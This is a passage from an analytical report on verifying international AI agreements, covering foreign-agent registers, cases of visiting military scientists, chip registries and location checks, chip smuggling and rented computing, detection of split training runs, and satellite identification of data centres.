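| US: section 951 | Yes, if a foreign government directs the work and no exception applies | At least 25 people charged in 2022; 3 prosecutions in fiscal 2026 up to May |
| UK: political tier | No | 11 entries on the scheme's public register in March 2026 |
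| UK: enhanced tier | Yes, if Russia or Iran directs the work | Mostly unpublished |
| Australia | No, unless the work involves political influence | A parliamentary committee called registrations low in 2024 |
| Canada | No, unless the work involves political influence | About 30 submissions by October 2026 |

It is also unclear how complete Canada's foreign influence registry is. Western Standard's *Foreign influence registry receives only 30 filings* reports that the registry had about 30 submissions by its first deadline, 3 October 2026, and had published two. A government analysis had estimated, partly by modelling on other countries' registers, that the law could affect 2,422 businesses and individuals. An opposition MP used these figures to put compliance at one per cent, but calculating the rate requires knowing how many people have arrangements that meet the law's conditions, and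 the commissioner told MPs he did not know that number.

Some American states have started their own registers. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) reported no registrations in the first six months of a law on agents of "adversary nations" and foreign terrorist organisations. Nebraska may have no such agents, or it may have agents who did not register.

### Visiting scientists who conceal a military employer

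Alex Joske's *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is the best-known attempt to find foreign military scientists in other countries' universities. Joske searched Chinese-language military publications and scientific papers for names and workplaces, then compared them with what the same people wrote about themselves in English. He also checked whether the institutions the scientists named were real.

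Some of the affiliations that Chinese military scientists gave were cover names. Scientists from the military's Information Engineering University presented themselves as staff of the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", which sounds civilian. Others, from the missile forces' university, used the name "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". A host state can check whether such an institute exists, since a real one would have its own buildings, leadership and students.

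Joske estimated that China's military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. He found that dozens had obscured their military affiliation, but most had not, and many openly named a well-known military university. Joint papers by Chinese military scientists and foreign colleagues grew nearly eightfold between 2007 and 2017, which suggests that much of the work was public. The study is strong evidence that some visitors hid their employer but much weaker evidence of hidden projects, because researchers who publish their results with a foreign professor have disclosed at least part of their work.

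In 2020, American prosecutors charged several visiting Chinese researchers with visa fraud, alleging that they had denied serving in the military on their visa applications. One of them, Kaikai Zhao, was studying machine learning and AI at Indiana University. Another, Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, went to the Chinese consulate in San Francisco after FBI agents questioned her. They arrested her only after she left the consulate.

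In July 2021, days before Tang's trial, prosecutors dropped the charges against five of the researchers, including these two. A draft report by FBI analysts had raised doubts about whether the visa form's question on military service was clear enough for people at Chinese military universities, some of whom hold civilian posts. The Justice Department said the defendants had already spent about a year in detention or under other restrictions, roughly as long as any likely sentence. No court decided whether the five had lied, and they were not charged with secretly developing anything for China.

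The investigation had larger effects outside court. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said in December 2020 that more than 1,000 researchers with ties to the Chinese military had left the country. His figure does not show how many had concealed those ties, since some people may leave after an FBI interview only because they are afraid.

Prosecutors charged Yanqing Ye, a Boston University student, in January 2020. According to the indictment, she was a lieutenant in the Chinese military and carried out assignments for its officers while she studied, including research on American military websites. She had returned to China, so no court has tested the evidence. If the allegations are true, she was doing undisclosed work for a foreign state under cover of an ordinary student visa, and she would not have been on the embassy's staff list.

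### State direction and private theft

A host state that catches someone with stolen AI files still has to find out whom the theft was for. The files look the same whether an employee took them to start a company, to impress a new employer or on the orders of a foreign ministry.

A jury found state direction in the case of Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering. Working for an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, he bought background reports on eight people in the United States whom the ministry might recruit, several of them at defence contractors. In September 2022 the jury convicted him of violating section 951 and of lying to the US Army, which he had joined, but acquitted him of wire fraud. The evidence included his messages and meetings with the officer, which proved a relationship that could not be proved from his nationality and visa.

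Linwei Ding's case involved AI but did not establish the same thing. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with two technology companies in China. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure at an international level. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

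To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They do not have to show that the government asked for it, and they did not charge Ding as a foreign agent. The verdict therefore supports the claim that he meant to help the Chinese state, but it does not show that Chinese officials were running an AI project through him in California. Talent programmes make it harder to tell whether a government directed a theft or the person acted on their own initiative, because a government can offer rewards for useful technology and leave applicants to decide how to get it.

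Separating these cases mostly requires evidence of communication and money, such as instructions, reports back, payments from a ministry, or meetings between the suspect and an officer using a false name. Access logs can show what someone took, but they seldom show why the person took it.

### The China Initiative and wrongful suspicion

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows what can happen when a host state searches for hidden foreign ties among its scientists. The department set it up to counter economic espionage, but many cases concerned what researchers had written on grant forms. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases it had linked to the initiative. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

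Several of the cases against academics failed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud the agency.
- Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, was accused of omitting Chinese positions from a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 after Energy Department officials said that he had not been required to disclose them.
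- Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the fourth in 2024 because the false statement had not mattered to any funding decision.

In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of making false statements about his paid work for a Chinese university and talent programme, and of tax offences. His sentence was the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of house arrest. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with spying in this case or in the three that failed.

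Chen's case showed that an investigator who finds a foreign post missing from a form first needs to know whether the form asked for it. In all four cases the missing information was about a scientist's affiliations, and prosecutors then had to show that leaving it out was a crime.

Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, ended the initiative under that name. He said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but grouping the cases together had created a harmful perception of bias. Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, a host that drives AI researchers away could strengthen the foreign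 programmes it fears, and those who stay may be less willing to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour.

Clearer questions would prevent some of these mistakes. A host could ask every visiting AI researcher, from any country, to name each current employer and funder and any military post or rank, and could give examples of what counts. Honest visitors would then know what to disclose, and investigators would have a specific answer to check before they accused anyone.

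## What can registries of AI chips and data centres show?

AI chips are easier to count than researchers because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors with access to these companies' factories could count new chips before anyone could hide them.

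A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. No international registry of this kind is known to exist. The idea comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a "chip owner directory" that rival governments could all trust. The Chinchilla in the title is a language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

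In Shavit's design, with the building added as later proposals suggest, a registry would follow each chip through six steps:

1. The factory gives the chip a permanent serial number. Inspectors monitor the production line, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, so they know how many chips it makes. If unfinished chips disappear on the way to another plant, the last company to hold them must answer for the loss.
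2. When the chip reaches its first owner, the registry links the serial number to that owner.
3. The owner reports the building where it has installed the chip.
4. The owner reports every later sale or move.
5. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
6. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, the owner reports that too. If one owner loses a large number at once, inspectors investigate.

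For a spot check, an inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. A government that does not want foreigners in its buildings might prefer to send the server. The inspector confirms the serial number and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit also proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, which the owner would have to match to a declared training run. Chipmakers would first need to add this function.

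Random checks can reveal missing chips without inspectors having to see every chip. Suppose a state has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. Each check has a 1% chance of picking a missing chip, so the chance that *n* checks find none of them is 0.99^*n*. Inspectors would need about 230 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, or about 2,300 if only 100 were missing.

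Catching a forbidden training run is a slightly different problem, because inspectors need to find a chip that took part and still holds the evidence. Shavit calculated how many H100s they would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of the training run | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
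|---|---:|---:|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large training runs are easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip checks a year if the worldwide stock were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

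The number of checks rises with the world's total computing power. The combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Another year of growth at that pace would raise Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors to about 600 for a training run of the same size.

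Inspectors choose which chips to check from the serial numbers in the registry, so they cannot select an unregistered chip, however many inspectors there are.

### Location checks and the American bills

The United States has come closest to requiring a registry, though only for chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to countries such as China. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that this was the last approval the bill needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. An advocate of such laws had given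 at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods including audits, inventories and electronic location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that if audits are only "periodic", inspected organisations could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants inspections at random times or at very short notice.

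An electronic location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the message and reply take at most four thousandths of a second in total, the chip must be within about 400 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key to show that the reply comes from that chip.

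Scher and Thiergart identify theft of this key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could leave a cheap computer at the approved address to answer location checks in place of a chip that is in another country. A government with the chip in its own laboratory would have plenty of time to try to extract it. But a location check can reveal only a chip's general area, so a government may accept it more readily than an on-site inspection.

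The industry has given conflicting answers in public and in private about whether these checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing.

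Nvidia has since adopted a version of its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from each server, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays to assess location. It can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

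The system covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

All of this gives information to Nvidia and the American government. The bill would not make the United States tell anyone about chips on its own territory, so it would not help China or any other state verify American conduct. An international registry would have to cover every party's chips, including those of the United States, which designs most of them.

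### Finding 20 million chips

Outsiders can estimate who owns most frontier chips without a registry. Epoch AI found owners for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, and assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other or unknown owners. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates rest on company disclosures and the work of outside analysts, so they are much less certain than a count of serial numbers would be.

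Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. A company may publish its total chip purchases, or an analyst may infer them from its spending, but the total does not show how the company divided the chips among dozens of buildings. Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of data centres, but the sites in it hold only about 3 million frontier chips, or 15% of the world's total. The catalogue covers large facilities whose details Epoch AI's researchers could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. The other 85% of chips are mostly in ordinary commercial use at sites nobody has catalogued, so the catalogue's low coverage is weak evidence of secret projects.

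Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They judge that further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, so a hidden cluster could contain at most about that many.

The limit rests on a judgement about how many more chips researchers could trace, and Koopmanschap and Barten present it as approximate. It rules out very little, because a million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours. The calculation also assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden, although a government could secretly use part of a large company's stock.

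The figures will also go out of date quickly, since so many of the world's chips are new. Totals are hard to compare because chips differ so much. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Chips compare differently when they run AI agents. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much of that work as its older H200, a much bigger lead than it has in peak speed. A registry would therefore need to record each chip's type as well as its serial number.

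### Lists of data centres

A registry could list buildings instead of chips, and some governments already collect such information for other reasons. Since 2024, EU energy efficiency rules have required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power roughly 500 H100-equivalents, to report each site's size and its energy and water use. But the rules exempt sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and the reports don't list AI chips because they are about energy. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host state with both figures could question operators whose sites draw far more power than their declared chips need.

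Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. A state can build a data centre in almost any country with local contractors, whereas the chips come from a few factories. A list of large data centres might also miss a group of small ones that share a training run. The list could also be long. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

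A registry of data centres would help inspectors check a registry of chips. If the chip registry places 8,000 chips in a building with power and cooling for only 2,000, inspectors know to question that entry.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls have been an unintended test of how well chips can be tracked. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and researchers have tried to estimate how many get there anyway.

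Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The same article gives a figure of 276,000 for 2026, based on an assumption by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that 4% of planned American production would be smuggled. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites a much higher estimate from Epoch AI of about two million advanced chips over 2024 and 2025, through schemes that hid their destination.

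The first and third estimates probably include different chips, since otherwise smuggling would have grown more than tenfold in a year. The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1.12 million chips in the ownership count for China. If the two million were comparable chips, the count must have listed at least 880,000 of them under other or unknown owners, or wrongly assigned them to a known company. Those chips alone would account for nearly all of Koopmanschap and Barten's margin of a million, before considering any covert project elsewhere.

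ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated all the computing available to China, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad. One researcher added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. Another independently estimated how much computing China's models would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers were confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten, mainly because so little is known about smuggling and remote use.

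Documented purchases are much smaller than any of these estimates. C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026. It said some buyers had links to the defence and intelligence sectors. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that the researchers counted only purchases that named the chips, so they missed any made under vaguer contracts. Even so, a contract that names both the chip and a military buyer could help a verifying state find an undisclosed project.

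C4ADS also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some customs entries for valuable shipments gave no weight, freight cost or insurance cost, and some declared suspiciously round values. A registry could make such records easier to check, because a chip whose serial number is recorded as sold to a company in Malaysia should not turn up in Shanghai.

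Prosecutors have alleged smuggling on a much larger scale. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik News (2026), a Russian state outlet. US and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. Fernholz cites a Bloomberg report that a firm linked to a Megaspeed executive helped smuggle banned chips to a data centre in Shanghai. These allegations mostly concern commercial supply, and none shows that a Chinese ministry was running a secret AI project.

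### Computing rented in another country

Instead of smuggling chips, a state's engineers can send data and code to a data centre abroad and download the finished model. Fernholz cites Epoch AI's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and describes data centres there as a popular source of computing for Chinese firms.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights (the numbers that make up a model) of leading Chinese systems and concluded that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. If his method is sound, an analyst can tell from a model's weights what type of chip its developers used, but not whether the chips were in Shanghai or Malaysia. The method also requires a copy of the weights, which a covert project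 would not publish.

A 2024 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes described two such rentals. A former bitcoin miner moved more than 300 servers with H100 chips to Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. A Shanghai start-up that could not rent computing power from Amazon used more than 400 servers in California through a broker. Some rental services identified both sides of a contract only by a string of letters and numbers and took payment in cryptocurrency, so even the man who supplied the Brisbane servers might not know who his customers were. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangements were legal at the time.

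Both cases would look normal in a chip registry, because the servers had lawful owners in Australia and California and stayed where those owners had put them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* treats ownership and use as separate questions for this reason, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Its estimates of use cover five large American developers, so they would not identify a foreign ministry that rents computing through a broker.

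### What cloud companies must ask their customers

Customer checks can reveal users that a chip registry misses. Cloud companies already record their customers' names, billing addresses, payment cards and internet addresses. "Know your customer" rules, which governments first developed for banks, also require a company to find out who really owns or controls its client.

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to rented computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The rule applies to data centres anywhere that use controlled American chips. A licence is necessary if a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia,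 Iran or another country under an American arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by renting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to name its customers, officials will presume that the chip supplier knew of a forbidden use.

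The limit still allows substantial computation. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in a year, the level at which the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission. A government could also conceal its role by using a company whose registered owners live in an unrestricted country. The records go to suppliers and American officials, so they would help another verifying state only if the United States chose to share them.

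The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had backed a bill to give it the authority to regulate this, apparently because it thought the law needed to change.

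### Splitting one job among several providers

Even accurate customer records may not reveal a large project if the customer divides it up. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to money launderers splitting a large sum into deposits too small for a bank to report. A developer could run the parts of a job one after another, run them at the same time on different accounts, or disguise the work as something else, such as weather forecasting.

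Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer splits a job of that size into 20 equal parts and runs four with each of five providers. Each provider would see jobs totalling 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. Only someone with records from all five could see that the total reaches the threshold.

Seferis and Fist therefore propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, using customer codes instead of names. The first of their method's two stages compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and one above only some of them counts as possible training. The limit for total operations is set low, around 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26, so that the parts of a split job can still be detected.

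The second stage adds up one customer's suspicious jobs over every period of time. It combines jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran side by side if they exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, inspectors look more closely. Disguising the work is of limited help, because a customer who adds fake activity must still run the operations that training needs.

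Seferis and Fist argue for the method but do not test it on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten providers worldwide could host a leading training run, and that these providers would share their data. They identify one technical way the method could fail, which is if a developer splits training into separate parts that exchange almost no data. Researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of about 500 in small experiments, but Seferis and Fist argue that for a leading model even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be easy to notice.

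A foreign government could also evade the method by renting computing through front companies, because the second stage adds up jobs by customer. An intelligence agency using 20 front companies would look to the central body like 20 small customers. To connect them, the central body would need to know who controlled each company or notice that their machines were sending data to one another.

### Chips that a registry would miss

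Chips sold before a registry begins are its most immediate gap. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Companies have now sold millions. A new registry would have to rely on owners to declare the chips they already had, and owners with something to hide would be the least reliable. Older chips matter less as newer ones get faster, but they could still support the small experiments that lead to many improvements in AI.

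Domestically made chips are harder to track, because the factory belongs to the inspected state. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. American customs records and Nvidia's software do not cover Huawei's chips. Counting them would require China to admit inspectors to its factories, or others to estimate production from its purchases of equipment and memory. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, but that is still a great deal of computing to leave out of a registry.

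Owners can also make false entries. If a state with a million registered chips reports that 3% break each year, 30,000 chips leave the registry annually, and some of them might still be working in another building. Inspectors could ask to see broken chips before removing them from the registry, but unless serial numbers were very hard to copy, the state could damage cheap or obsolete chips and present those instead.

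An army may, within the rules, run a classified data centre for logistics or code-breaking, but it would not want a rival to know the centre's address or how many chips it has. A confidential registry could record the number of chips without the address, and the army could send a sample of the chips to a neutral site for checking. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to stay outside the monitoring, partly because nobody can yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. But exempting even 5% of a million chips would leave 50,000 that inspectors could not check.

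## What can be detected without the other state's cooperation?

A government that keeps chips out of a registry still has to house, power and cool them, and other states can look for signs of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classifies any method that needs little or no access from the suspected state as national technical means. Satellite images and intercepted messages fit that description best. Building permits, electricity records and purchase notices often come from the suspected state's own offices, which can stop releasing them.

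Scher notes that nuclear arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START, which expired in February 2026, barred the parties from interfering with each other's technical monitoring. No known AI agreement contains such a ban, so a government can hide a data centre from foreign satellites without breaking a commitment to other states.

### Recognising a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute's researchers tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They look for cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building, and for rows of backup generators. They also look for an electrical substation nearby, which in China often sits inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

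The search usually starts with a tip. After reading news reports of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of capacity, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. The researchers count the units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

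In other cases the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. The researchers had adjusted their model to fit those reference values, so it may be less accurate on new sites. They expect 80% of their estimates of computing power, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the power supplied to a building's computers by what each chip and its supporting equipment use. A building that supplies 100 MW to its computers and uses 1-kilowatt chips would hold about 57,000 of them. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the number between 41,000 and 80,000. Analysts also have to know the type of chip, which Epoch AI often infers from the owner's recent purchases, but nobody outside a covert project would know the owner.

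Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception, since they have no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment gets denser. Analysts can also misread visible equipment. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

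On 3 December 2026 the institute estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten reported a much lower figure, 15% of frontier chips, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and local governments put permits online. The method's success there is weak evidence of how well it would work against a secretive ministry.

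### Checking an owner's claims against images and permits

Satellite images are most useful when someone has made a specific claim about a known place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example. Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and part of the main building still had bare foundations in late August.

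The company might have meant something else by "steel structures". A state could use the same excuse, so a declaration should refer to things a satellite can see, such as a finished roof or the number of cooling units.

The other example is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The permit worked like a declaration because it gave a number that anyone could check against a photograph. But the aerial photographs came from a private flight over an American city, and a foreign government could refuse to allow such a flight over its territory.

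Backup generators burn diesel, so American data center owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list every generator and its power. The owner's name is less reliable. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes projects that operate under opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. An analyst can still find the building from the permit and look for the real owner. A military site may never appear in a public permit database.

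Baker and colleagues also suggest looking at suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips. A cooling company's announcement or delivery record might reveal a building its owner had not disclosed.

### Clymer's satellite classifier

Finding a site without a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to this kind of search, partly because recent images are hard to get. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, but people or software must still examine the buildings in the images.

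In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program for recognising data centres from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, among facilities of known power capacity, it recognised every one above 10 MW and missed every one below. Only four were below 10 MW, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

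Four misses are weak evidence of what satellites can't find. A program that recognised half of all small facilities would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no facility between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

The reliability of the perfect score above 10 MW depends just as much on the number of facilities, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten facilities, or 97% if there were 100.

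They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 100 of them data centres above 10 MW. A program that recognised all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would have to check each one against power lines, permits or better images before anyone could ask the inspected state about it.

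### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes. The last column of the table shows how long each facility's chips would need to perform 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU requires companies to report a model. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
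|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive | 8 years |

They conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, so a row of tall towers beside it looks out of place.

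The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those many ordinary businesses use. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units. A cooling tower might stand out more or less in a country with a different climate and different buildings.

Electricity use can also draw attention to a large site, but not to a small one. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. A steady 10 MW load would therefore give an analyst a reason to look at a building. It would not show what was inside, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity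 of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of similar electricity customers.

The verifying state would also need records from the local power company, and the inspected state could refuse to hand them over. A site that generates its own power would not appear in them. When the records are available, they complement images well, because a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse should not draw 10 MW all night.

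Thermal images taken from space could also help show whether a completed building is in use, which is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres and said it revealed activity inside. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and heat alone would not distinguish it from a site that trains AI.

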